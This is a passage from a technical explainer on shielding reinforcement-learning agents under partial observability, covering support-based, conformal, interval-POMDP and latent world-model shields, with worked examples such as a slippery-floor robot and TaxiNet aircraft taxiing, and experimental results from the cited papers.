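Suppose the robot starts at (1, 3) and the shield has this information. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it is.

| Step | Move | Walls felt | Possible cells | Moves that cannot end in a pit |
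|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | west | (1, 3) | all |
| 1 | east | none | (2, 3), (3, 3) | north, south, west |
| 2 | north | north | (2, 5), (3, 5) | all |
| 3 | east | north | (3, 5), (4, 5) | north, east, west |
| 4 | east | north and east | (5, 5) | all |

After the first move, the robot could be in either of two cells, because it may have slid. The wall it feels after the second move shows that it slid on that move, but not which column it is in. After the fourth move, only the corner matches its observations, so its position is certain again.

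At step 3, the shield blocks south because the robot might be at (4, 5) and slide into the pit. The probability that it is there is only about 0.18, and it would also have to slide, so the risk of going south is about 1.8 percent. A shield based on supports blocks the move anyway, since a support doesn't record how likely each of its states is.

### Winning supports

A support is *winning* if there is a policy, based only on past actions and labels, that meets the specification with probability one from every state in the support. The shield then applies the rule

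Allowed(B) = {a : every support that can follow B after action a is winning}.

For a safety specification, we can find the winning supports by the same elimination as in the safety game, treating supports as positions. The elimination starts with all supports that contain no unsafe state.

A support can be losing even if each of its states is harmless by itself. For example, if the robot's wall sensors also fail, it can detect only whether it has fallen. The four cells around the pit at (4, 3) then form a losing support, because no move is safe in all four.

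Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use the fact that every subset of a winning support is also winning, because a policy that works for all the states in a set works for any subset of them. With working wall sensors, moving west is safe in all eight cells without a wall, and every other label outside the pits also has a move that is safe in all its cells. Eight checks, one per label, therefore show that all 286 possible supports outside the pits are winning. This is why the table only had to cover one step ahead.

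Junges and colleagues also require the agent to reach a goal with probability one, so a support is winning only if the agent can do this while avoiding the unsafe states. The shield keeps the agent out of dead ends, but it can't make the agent go to the goal. The agent could move back and forth between two safe cells forever. Junges and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability one if it is *fair*, meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action in any situation that recurs forever. The proof sets no limit on how long this takes.

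### A model without probabilities

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (AAAI 2023), Carr, Jansen, Junges and Topcu combined these shields with deep reinforcement learning. Their shield needs only a partial model of the environment, which lists the possible transitions and the observations each state can produce. The probabilities and rewards can be unknown.

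The support, which is the set of states the system could be in, is enough for a guarantee that holds with probability one. It contains the real state at the start, and each update keeps every state that is still possible, so it always contains the real state. The rest of the proof is the same as for the safety game, and neither part uses the probabilities of the states in the support. A guarantee such as "at most 1 percent risk" would require these probabilities, because the risk depends on them.

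If the specification only covers what to avoid, the partial model can include transitions that don't exist, though they make the shield more cautious. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions. Suppose the model shows an open door on the only route to the goal, but the door is locked. The shield would then allow the agent to walk into a room from which it can never reach the goal.

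A missing transition is dangerous in both cases. If spilled oil makes a three-cell slide possible and the model doesn't include it, the support may no longer contain the robot's real position. An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, warns that the shielded agent may then violate the specification. It defends the assumption on the grounds that engineers often have only rough estimates of probabilities but understand much better which transitions exist.

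The support must also be complete. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, approximate it with a sample of simulated states and point out that the sample can miss an unsafe state. If observations can be wrong, the support must include every state that could have produced them. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found that the shield can then become too conservative to be useful.

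### Blocking actions or informing the agent

Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested their shields in six gridworlds with five learning algorithms: DQN, double DQN, PPO, a discrete version of SAC, and REINFORCE. The numbers of supports come from Junges and colleagues, who used the same gridworlds.

| Gridworld | Task | Hidden from the agent | States | Supports | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
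| Obstacle | reach the exit without entering a trap | its position, unless it is at a trap or the exit | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s |
| Refuel | cross the grid without running out of fuel | exact position and battery level | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s |
| Rocks | deliver a valuable rock | which rocks are dangerous, until it tests them | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s |
| Evade | escape from a faster robot | the robot, when it is out of range | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 142 s |
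| Intercept | catch a robot before it leaves | the robot, when it is out of view | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 s |
| Avoid | get past patrolling robots | their exact positions | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 s |

A shield affects learning by blocking actions and by computing a support that the agent could also use. To separate these effects, the researchers also tested a *state estimator*, which gives the agent the support as an extra input but blocks no actions.

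Only the shielded agents never violated the specification. The shield also sped up learning more than the state estimator did. In Obstacle, one unshielded agent received the observation, the support and even the shield's list of allowed actions as input, but it did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. An agent that only receives the list as input must first learn what the list means from accidents.

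Obstacle also shows how an agent with a good estimate can choose to take a risk. An unshielded DQN agent took the support as input and didn't know which of two columns it was in. It estimated the value of going south at 784 points and going west at 733, because going south helped a lot in one column, although it risked a collision in the other. It went south twice and hit a trap.

Much of the faster learning comes from longer episodes. An agent that moves at random in Obstacle crashes after about 12 steps. With a shield it can't crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it gets the reward early in training.

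The shield made little difference to learning in Evade. It mostly blocked moves with a very low probability of collision, so an unshielded agent rarely collided when it took them. Random moves led to the exit in about 1 percent of episodes without a shield and 8 percent with one. In Refuel, a shield could lower the reward when episodes were very short. The shielded agent turned back to recharge and ran out of time, while the unshielded one risked running out of fuel and often reached the goal within 13 steps.

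### Switching the shield off after training

A shield based on supports may be stricter than the designer would like, so the designer might use it only as a training aid. Carr, Jansen and colleagues suggest this for cases where a violation is unfortunate but not critical to safety. They trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off completely or phased it out by applying it at each decision with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

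The abstract of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* states that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". The paper's own counts for REINFORCE, averaged over the six gridworlds, show that this is not strictly true:

| | Violations during training (5,000 episodes) | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
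| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Smooth switch-off | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, the agent violated the specification in almost half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. A shielded agent never tries a blocked action, so it has no experience of its effects. During the smooth switch-off, the agent occasionally takes such an action and receives the penalty, while the shield still prevents most of the others. The low count of 27 violations during training is therefore partly due to the shield's remaining influence. But the agent committed only five violations after training, which shows that it had learned most of the shield's restrictions.

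The guarantee no longer applies once the shield is off. The theorem covers only policies that always choose allowed actions, but REINFORCE samples actions from probabilities produced by a neural network. Such a network usually gives every available action some probability, so a violation remains possible, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of episodes. Restoring the guarantee would require proving that the trained policy never chooses a blocked action in any support it can reach.

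Switching off the shield also doesn't remove the need for the partial model. The agents in the switch-off experiment used the support as their input, so the program still had to compute it at every step.

### Billions of supports for 37 states

All states in a support have the same label. If n_z states have label z, the number of supports is

Σ (2^(n_z) − 1),

where the sum runs over all labels. For the robot with wall sensors, the largest group has eight cells, which gives the 286 supports mentioned above. If the robot feels only whether it has fallen, all 23 safe cells share one label and there are about 8.4 million supports. Obstacle has only 37 states, but about 30 of them look the same, which results in more than a billion supports.

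Deciding whether a support is winning is EXPTIME-complete when the agent must also reach a goal, so any general method needs exponential time in the worst case. Junges and colleagues first tried to analyse all supports with a model checker that stores large sets compactly. This approach solved only 3 of 12 test problems within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory.

Their faster method searches for simple policies and combines them. In one example maze, three corridors look the same from inside. The middle one leads south to a piece of cheese, and the outer two lead south to traps. An agent that knows it is in one of the outer corridors has to go north, but in the middle corridor it has to go south, so no policy based only on the current label works for both. The method first finds a policy that wins from the two corners above the outer corridors, then adds it as a single "shortcut" action.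 The outer corridors then have a simple solution, which is to go north and take the shortcut.

This method solved all 12 problems, the slowest in under 13 minutes. It can miss some winning supports, which makes the shield stricter but not unsafe. It appeared to find every winning support on these problems.

### Splitting the problem into parts

Another way to reduce computation is to build separate shields for parts of the environment. Sheng and colleagues did this in 2023 for a grid with four rooms. They first computed the winning supports of the room that contains the goal. A neighbouring room could then use an exit as its own goal, provided the exit led to a winning support in the room already solved. They worked backwards in this way through all the rooms.

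Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into parts and compute a shield for each part in parallel. Each part contains some of the states, plus every state that the agent can reach from them in one step. In that part's model, the agent never leaves these extra states, because another part covers what happens there. At runtime, the program tracks the support, gives each shield the states of the support that are in its part, and allows only the actions that all these shields allow.

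The paper's safety theorem has two conditions. First, every state must belong to at least one part, and every possible initial state must be an initial state of the part that contains it. Second, the supports of the parts must add up to the support for the whole environment. According to the paper, this holds if all parts process the same actions and observations and copy the original transitions correctly.

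The researchers chose the parts by hand, dividing Obstacle and Refuel into quadrants, and Evade and Intercept into 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's.

| | States | Time for a single shield | States per part | Total time for the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, width 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, width 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, width 20 | 401 | over 100,000 s | 145 | 1,605 s |
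| Refuel, width 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, width 16 | 4,609 | over 100,000 s | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Intercept, width 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, width 16 | 49,235 | over 100,000 s | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The paper claims a hundredfold improvement in the size of the environments, but the table shows a smaller improvement when size is measured in states. The largest Intercept problem solved in parts has about five times as many states as the largest solved with a single shield. For Refuel, it has about four times as many.

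Agents with the combined shields had no violations during or after training. They reached the goal in 75 percent of training runs, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield and 25 percent for agents without one. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95 percent of runs.

The theorem shows that no allowed action leads directly to an unsafe state, but it doesn't show that there is always an allowed action. In the earlier cart example, one part could cover distances of 5 metres or more from the wall, and a second part the rest. At 5.5 metres and 3.5 m/s, the cart can still stop if it brakes. If it coasts, it enters the second part at 2 metres and 3.5 m/s, where it will crash even if it brakes. The first part's shield allows coasting because the cart leaves that part without crashing. The second part's shield then blocks every action, but this doesn't stop the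 cart.

The parts' shields can also conflict. Suppose the robot senses only whether it has fallen, and one part covers columns 1 to 3 of its floor while the other covers columns 4 and 5. If the robot could be in any of the four cells around the pit at (4, 3), the first part's shield allows every move except east and the second part's allows only east, so they have no allowed move in common. Neither shield prevents the robot from getting into this situation, because each has a winning support.

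A designer can rule out the cart's problem by checking that every state where the agent can enter a part is winning in that part, much as Sheng and colleagues do for the exits of their rooms. Ruling out the robot's problem requires checking supports that span several parts, and the number of such supports again grows exponentially with the number of states that share a label.

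## What happens when a classifier produces the labels?

The robot's wall sensors give accurate readings, though these don't show which cell it is in. A neural network that computes labels from camera images can get them wrong. If it does, the shield looks up the allowed actions for a state the system isn't in.

A common test case is aircraft taxiing. Boeing is developing an experimental system that keeps a plane near the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a controller steers using these estimates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives the safety limits as 8 metres and 35 degrees.

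*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) models the task with five classes of distance and three of heading. At each step the plane rolls forward and goes straight, left or right. It carries out the chosen action with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05.

Suppose the plane is in the rightmost class. If it points straight ahead, going straight has a next-step risk of 0.05, because the plane leaves the taxiway only if it veers right by mistake. If it is angled to the right, going straight has a risk of 0.95, and the only sensible action is left, with a risk of 0.1. A shield that limits next-step risk to 0.1 therefore allows "straight" when the plane points straight ahead and blocks it when the plane is angled to the right. But if the network classifies the angled plane as pointing straight ahead, the shield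 allows "straight" despite its 0.95 risk of taking the plane off the taxiway.

### From a confusion matrix to emission probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often TaxiNet makes such mistakes. They ran it on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it reported each class for each true class. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix. For the heading, it looks like this:

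| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total estimates the emission probability. TaxiNet classifies a plane angled to the right as straight with probability 744/1,972 = 0.377, and correctly with probability 0.516.

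These few numbers replace the camera, the weather and the network, so a model checker can analyse the taxiing system like any other probabilistic model. The size of the table doesn't depend on the size of the network. However, the method assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change. The model also treats errors in successive images as independent once the true states are known. Glare that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next, which makes long runs of errors more likely than the model predicts.

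Păsăreanu and colleagues also propose a check that runs alongside the network. It uses rules extracted from the network to recognise images on which the network is more likely to be right. In their test set, 82 percent of the images passed. When an image fails, the system takes another one, and stops after a set number of failures in a row.

### Making risky actions less likely

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, feed uncertain sensor readings directly into the shield. Their shield doesn't block actions but makes risky ones less likely. If the agent would choose action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the shield changes this to

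π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) · π(a′ | s),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. In their example, a car's sensor reports an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the car would otherwise accelerate or brake with equal probability, and braking is always safe, the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to about 0.22.

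The agent can still take an action unless the shield is certain that the action is unsafe, so this method can't guarantee safety. Yang and colleagues tested it in three game environments with sensors that were more than 99 percent accurate. Their agents committed 24.5 percent fewer violations than agents with a blocking shield like the one by Hunt and colleagues, which needs each reading rounded to yes or no. With perfect sensors the reduction was 25.7 percent, so most of the improvement probably doesn't come from how the method handles noise.

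In a car race, the blocking shield led to 18 percent more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected the grass beside the track but not the car's inertia, so the labels lacked a feature that matters for safety.

The shield normally checks only the next step. Looking three steps ahead reduced the normalized number of violations in Pac-Man from 0.82 to 0.57, but a single evaluation took 27 seconds with four steps. The manoeuvre-based method by Ascari and colleagues extends this shield to longer horizons.

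### Allowing only what is safe for every candidate

Scarbro and colleagues keep the blocking shield but have the classifier return a set of possible states instead of a single one. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any classifier that assigns a probability to each class. It needs calibration images, which have known states and were not used to train the classifier. In its standard form, the method takes the probability that the classifier gave to the true class of each calibration image and chooses a cutoff that slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of these probabilities reach. For a new image, the set contains every class whose probability reaches the cutoff.

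If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. The conformal shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield allows it in every state in the set. If a plane is on the far right and its set contains "straight" and "angled right", the conformal shield therefore blocks going straight and allows going left.

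The set can also leave no allowed action. If it contains all three headings, the shield has to block left because the plane may already be angled left and would turn too far. It also has to block straight and right because the plane may be angled right. Scarbro and colleagues call this a *stuck* state. A real system could then take another picture, stop or alert a human operator.

### What the conformal shield is meant to guarantee

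Let σ(s, a) be the risk of action a in state s over the next n steps, assuming that the agent perceives every later state correctly. The ordinary shield allows a in s if σ(s, a) ≤ λ. For the conformal shield, Scarbro and colleagues want every allowed action to satisfy

P[σ(s, a) ≤ λ] ≥ 1 − α,

where s is the true state, which the shield doesn't know. They call this local safety. The probability covers the states and images that the shielded agent would encounter under the policy that is worst for safety.

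If the set contains the true state, every allowed action has an acceptable risk in that state, so the statement would follow from the conformal guarantee. But that guarantee covers only images from the same distribution as the calibration images, and the shielded agent may encounter images from a different distribution. Scarbro and colleagues say in their abstract that the construction results in local safety, but in the body of the paper they describe local safety only as a goal and leave the proof to future work.

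Even if proved, the statement would cover only one decision at a time. With α = 0.05, the true state could be missing from one set, on average, in a run of 20 steps.

The paper does prove a bound for whole runs, but only for perfect perception. If the initial state has an allowed action and the agent can't reach a stuck state, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n′ steps is at most

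1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 0.96, which is almost no protection. The bound can't be improved in general, because some systems reach it exactly. The condition about stuck states is also strong. Scarbro and colleagues construct a system in which the shielded agent gets stuck with probability as close to one as desired, even though it perceives every state correctly.

### More failures or more standstills

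Scarbro and colleagues placed a small simulated robot at random positions on a taxiway and collected 5,500 images. They trained a network on 60 percent of the images and used 15 percent for calibration. A model checker then computed the probabilities that the robot would fail, get stuck or succeed in runs of up to 30 steps.

Raising the confidence 1 − α from 0.95 to 0.995 made failures rarer but produced larger sets, so the agent got stuck more often. At 0.95 it rarely got stuck and was more likely to succeed than an agent whose shield used only the network's single best guess, but at the higher confidence levels it was less likely to succeed.

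The paper shows these results only as curves. Scarbro and Mangal later tested the same shield with a trained controller and the same network's error rates, and reported exact numbers for 20-step runs. At a confidence of 0.95, 75 percent of the runs failed and none got stuck. At 0.995, 12.5 percent failed, 85.5 percent got stuck, and 2 percent succeeded.

### The agent changes what the classifier sees

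The conformal guarantee is an average over all calibration images. Suppose the set contains the true state for 99 percent of images taken near the centre line but only 60 percent of those taken near the edge. If one calibration image in ten shows the edge, the overall coverage is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.951.

If the agent later spends half its time near the edge, the coverage falls to about 0.8, although neither the network nor the weather has changed. The average risk in an abstract state can also change with where the agent spends its time.

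Scarbro and Mangal call this *control-based shift*, meaning that a new policy changes how often each state occurs but not which images a given state produces. A shield makes such a shift likely because it is meant to change what the agent does. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration images with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but they haven't tested this. Scarbro and Mangal also note that conformal prediction has corrected versions for some kinds of shift, so the problem does not rule out the approach.

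Emission probabilities avoid this problem because each describes a single state. If TaxiNet misreads 37.7 percent of planes angled to the right as straight, that rate stays the same however often planes are angled to the right. But this is exactly true only if the states are truly discrete. A heading class covers a range of angles, and a slight angle is probably easier to miss than a large one. A policy that changes the typical angle within a class therefore changes the class's emission probabilities.

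*Deployment shift* is a change in the emission probabilities. Rain, a new camera or a different airport could cause it. Scarbro and Mangal also use the term for the difference between the true probabilities and estimates from limited data.

### Intervals for the classifier's errors

Scarbro and Mangal assume that the designer knows the system's dynamics exactly and estimates only the emission probabilities. They replace each estimate with a Clopper–Pearson interval. For example, the 744 misreadings among 1,972 images give a 95 percent interval from about 0.36 to 0.40. The result is an *interval POMDP*, in which each emission probability is known only to lie in an interval.

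All of these intervals must be correct at once, as with the intervals for the robot's transitions. TaxiNet's model has 16 states, including one for failure, and 16 possible observations, which gives 256 intervals. For an overall confidence of 95 percent, each interval can have an error probability of only about 0.0002.

Scarbro and Mangal argue that the intervals also make the shield robust to deployment shift, but this is true only if the new probabilities stay within the intervals. The width of an interval depends on the number of images, not on how much conditions might change. If rain raised the misreading rate from 0.377 to 0.5, the new rate would be far outside the interval.

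### From one belief to a set of beliefs

If the emission probabilities were known exactly, a shield could track a single belief. After each action and observation, it would predict the next state and then give more weight to states likely to produce the observation. When the emission probabilities are known only as intervals, each choice of values within them leads to a different belief, so the shield has to consider a set of beliefs.

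Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states. In taxiing terms, let state 1 be "straight" and state 2 "angled right", and suppose that the plane's heading doesn't change between two images. The belief in "straight" is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then reports "straight", which it does with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the plane is straight and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is angled right. The lowest possible new belief in "straight" combines the lowest old belief with the least favourable emission probabilities:

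0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54.

The opposite choices give 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87. The new belief in "straight" is therefore between 0.54 and 0.87.

The method also needs an ordinary shield Ω, which gives the safe actions Ω(s) for each true state s. For a belief b, the score of an action is the probability that Ω would allow it,

φ_a(b) = Σ b(s), summed over all states s with a ∈ Ω(s).

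The new shield allows the action if φ_a(b) ≥ β for every belief b in the set. If going straight is safe only in state 1, its lowest score in the example is 0.54, so the shield allows it at β = 0.5 but blocks it at β = 0.6.

A support-based shield would block the action in either case, because "angled right" remains possible.

### Enclosing the beliefs with linear programs

The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store. Its corners correspond to extreme choices of the emission probabilities, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore store only a lower and an upper bound on the belief in each state. The resulting region, which they call an *envelope*, contains every possible belief and some impossible ones.

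To update the bounds, they express one step of the belief calculation as a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. This takes three steps:

1. **Prediction.** The probability of being in state s′ after action a is y(s′) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s). This is already linear in the old belief b.
2. **Weighting by the observation.** The weight of each state is u(s) = y(s) · w(s), where the emission probability w(s) can take any value in its interval. A product of two unknowns is not linear. But if y ≥ L and w ≥ w⁻, then (y − L)(w − w⁻) ≥ 0, which gives the linear constraint u ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻. Three similar constraints limit u from the other sides. Together they admit every correct value of u and some incorrect ones.
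3. **Normalization.** The new belief is u(s) divided by the sum of all weights. A standard change of variables, the Charnes–Cooper transformation, turns this ratio into a linear objective without changing its optimum.

Minimizing and maximizing the new belief in each state gives the new bounds, so a model with n states needs about 2n linear programs per step. One more linear program per action then finds that action's lowest score.

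The approximation can only make the shield stricter, because enlarging a set never raises its lowest score. On TaxiNet, the lowest score over the envelope averaged about 0.05 to 0.06 below the lowest score that Scarbro and Mangal found by sampling possible beliefs. Part of this strictness comes from letting the emission probabilities vary within their intervals from step to step.

### A guarantee that fades with the horizon

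If the true emission probabilities lie in the intervals, every allowed action is safe according to Ω with probability at least β, given everything the shield has observed. To extend this to whole runs, Scarbro and Mangal assume a set C of safe states such that any action in Ω(s) keeps the system in C with probability at least γ, for every state s in C. If the run starts in C, the probability of staying there for H steps is then at least

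(β · γ)^H.

This holds with the overall confidence of the intervals, such as 95 percent. That confidence level accounts for the randomness in sampling the training data, while (βγ)^H concerns what happens during a run.

The proof multiplies the two probabilities at each step. This works only if Ω allows no action in states outside C and the system cannot return to C once it has left, as after a crash. Otherwise, states outside C could raise the score of an action that is dangerous in states inside C.

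With β and γ both at 0.99, the bound for 50 steps is

(0.99 × 0.99)^50 = 0.9801^50 ≈ 0.37.

The guarantee is 0.82 over 10 steps and 0.13 over 100 steps. A guarantee of 0.95 over 50 steps requires β and γ of about 0.9995 each. The designer can choose a higher β, but if the classifier can't provide that much certainty, the shield will block every action.

The bound falls so quickly because it allows for the full error at every step. In the experiments, γ was 1 and the highest β was 0.95, which gives a bound of 0.36 for a 20-step TaxiNet run. When emission probabilities were chosen randomly from the intervals, 66 percent of runs at this setting avoided failure. For Obstacle, a gridworld task with 25 steps, the bound was 0.28, and 94 percent of runs avoided failure. Both percentages include runs that got stuck, since a stuck system hasn't left the safe states.

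### Four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal tested five shields on four tasks. TaxiNet uses the confusion data from the real network. For CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they trained their own classifier. Obstacle and Refuel are modified versions of the gridworlds that Carr and colleagues used, with artificial sensor noise.

The *observation shield* uses only the current reading. The *single-belief shield* tracks one belief, calculated from point estimates. The *envelope shield* is the method that uses linear programs. The *sampling shield* replaces the envelope with 500 sampled beliefs. The fifth is Carr and colleagues' support-based shield.

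A neural network trained without a shield chose the actions. When a shield blocked its choice, the program picked an allowed action at random. If no action was allowed, the run counted as stuck. The table shows the percentages of failed and stuck runs when the emission probabilities were drawn at random from the intervals. Each entry comes from 200 runs at the value of β with the fewest failures.

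| | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States / observations | 16 / 16 | 50 / 3 | 82 / 82 | 344 / 29 |
| Steps per run | 20 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Observation shield (failed / stuck) | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based shield | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | not feasible |
| Single-belief shield | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampling shield | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
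| Envelope shield | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | not feasible | not feasible |

In CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters. In Obstacle, 50 states share three observations, and only shields that track probabilities over time let more than a few runs finish. In TaxiNet, the support-based shield has no winning support, because the noisy readings leave too many states possible.

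The envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield on both tasks where it could run, but more of its runs got stuck. When Scarbro and Mangal instead chose β to maximize successful runs, the single-belief shield completed 63 percent of TaxiNet runs and the envelope shield completed 53 percent. On Obstacle, the single-belief shield completed 42 percent and the envelope shield 31 percent.

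The safety advantage on TaxiNet is also uncertain. With 200 runs per entry, each failure rate has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 percentage points, and the researchers chose the best of nine values of β after seeing the results. They ran a separate test with different interval widths and with emission probabilities chosen to cause as many failures as possible. In the envelope shield's best result on that test, 27 percent of runs failed and 19.5 percent got stuck, while with the single-belief shield 29.5 percent failed and 0.5 percent got stuck.

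In Refuel at β = 0.5, the observation shield surprisingly completed 97 percent of the runs, with 3 percent failing and none stuck. The single-belief shield completed at most 62 percent. Here, the shields that tracked the danger more closely mostly left the agent stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal shield in the simulated taxiing environment. At the settings with the fewest failures, 32 percent of the runs with the envelope shield failed and 46 percent got stuck, compared with 12.5 and 85.5 percent for the conformal shield. The single-belief shield completed the most runs, 38 percent. The conformal shield completed at most about a quarter of its runs at any confidence level. It uses only the current image, whereas the other two also use earlier readings. The comparison doesn't show how control-based shift affects conformal coverage, because Scarbro and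 Mangal assumed there was no shift.

### What faster sampling gives up

On TaxiNet, the envelope shield needed 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. A delay of 83 milliseconds is short enough for a slowly taxiing plane, but the envelope shield's linear programs were impractical for CartPole's 82 states. Refuel, with 344 states, was too large for the support-based shield as well, because hiding the fuel level and possible collisions greatly increases the number of reachable supports.

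The sampling shield ran on all four tasks. It took 21 milliseconds per decision on TaxiNet and 384 on Refuel. At each step it draws 100 random sets of emission probabilities from the intervals, updates its stored beliefs with them, and keeps 500 of the updated beliefs. It then allows an action if its score is at least β for every belief the shield kept.

This shield is no longer sound, because the worst belief may not be among the samples. In the example with two headings, the score of 0.54 occurs only when three quantities take their least favourable values at once, which is rare in random draws. If the lowest sampled score is 0.58, a shield with β = 0.56 allows going straight, although the true minimum is below the threshold. The bound (βγ)^H therefore doesn't apply to the sampling shield, so neither of the two larger tasks had a shield with this guarantee.

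## Can a shield work on features that a neural network has learned?

The taxiing classifier learned to identify states that people had defined in advance. A neural network can also learn its own features, which have no names and no correct values to check them against. A shield that uses such features needs no hand-written abstract model, but its guarantee depends on errors that are hard to measure.

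### A world model with a safety label

These shields use a *world model*, a group of neural networks trained together to predict what an agent will observe. Suppose the robot on the slippery floor has only its ceiling camera. At step t, the world model represents the situation by a *latent state* (h_t, z_t), which consists of two lists of numbers. Four networks work with it:

1. A memory network computes h_t from the previous latent state and the last action.
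2. An encoder draws z_t from a distribution q(z | h_t, o_t), which depends on the memory and the new image o_t.
3. A prediction network gives a distribution p(z | h_t) for the same quantity without the image.
4. A label network uses the latent state to predict whether the real state is safe.

Other networks predict the reward and reconstruct the image. Training brings p close to q, so the program can simulate future steps by drawing each z from p, without a new image. Such a simulated future is called a *rollout*.

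The memory network and the encoder together act as the observation function, and the prediction network is the abstract model. Unlike an ordinary label, the latent state depends on the history, so it can include information that is missing from a single image.

### Shielding with rollouts

In 2021, He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, introduced *latent shielding*, which uses a world model in this way. During training, the environment reports after every step whether the agent has violated the specification. The label network learns from these reports. When the agent proposes an action, the shield does the following:

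1. It simulates the action from the current latent state, then lets the agent's own policy choose the next few actions, with some random noise.
2. It repeats this N times and counts the rollouts that contain at least one state labelled unsafe.
3. If their share exceeds a threshold, it tries the other actions until it finds one with a safe rollout. If there is none, it picks an action at random.

He and colleagues kept the shield off at the start of training because an untrained label network might mark every state as unsafe. The shield would then keep the agent away from the experiences that could correct the network. In a gridworld with image observations, they used the shield in every third episode after the first 10, every second episode after 20, and every episode after 30.

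Experiments on two tasks compared the latent shield with the shield by Giacobbe and Kroening, which looks ahead in an exact simulator. In the first task, a gridworld, the agent had to avoid red squares. In the second, it drove a car towards a cliff, and the controls sometimes repeated the previous action.

| | No shield | Latent shield | Simulator shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid: violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
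| Fixed grid: violations in training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Changing grids: violations per test episode | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Changing grids: violations in training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick half the time: violations per test episode | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Cliff, controls stick half the time: violations in training | 158 | 92 | 80 |

The latent shield helped much more after training than during it. On the changing grids, it prevented only 8 percent of the training violations. This low rate is partly unavoidable, because the label network can't learn what an unsafe state looks like until the agent has visited some.

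A shield that works well can make the world model worse. The agent with the simulator shield never entered a red square in the gridworld, and its world model predicted future images less accurately than the other agents' models did. He and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model had no examples of unsafe states to learn from. They also state that their shield doesn't guarantee safety in the real environment, since the shield is only as good as the learned model.

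### How many rollouts are enough?

In the gridworld, the shield used 20 rollouts and a threshold of 0.15, so it blocked an action if at least four rollouts were unsafe. With a perfect model, the shield would still let through an action with a 30 percent risk about 11 percent of the time, because that is the probability that three or fewer of the 20 rollouts are unsafe.

A larger number of rollouts gives a better estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many the shield needs. If the rollouts come from the true process, the estimated risk is within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

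m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where m is the number of rollouts. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05, so

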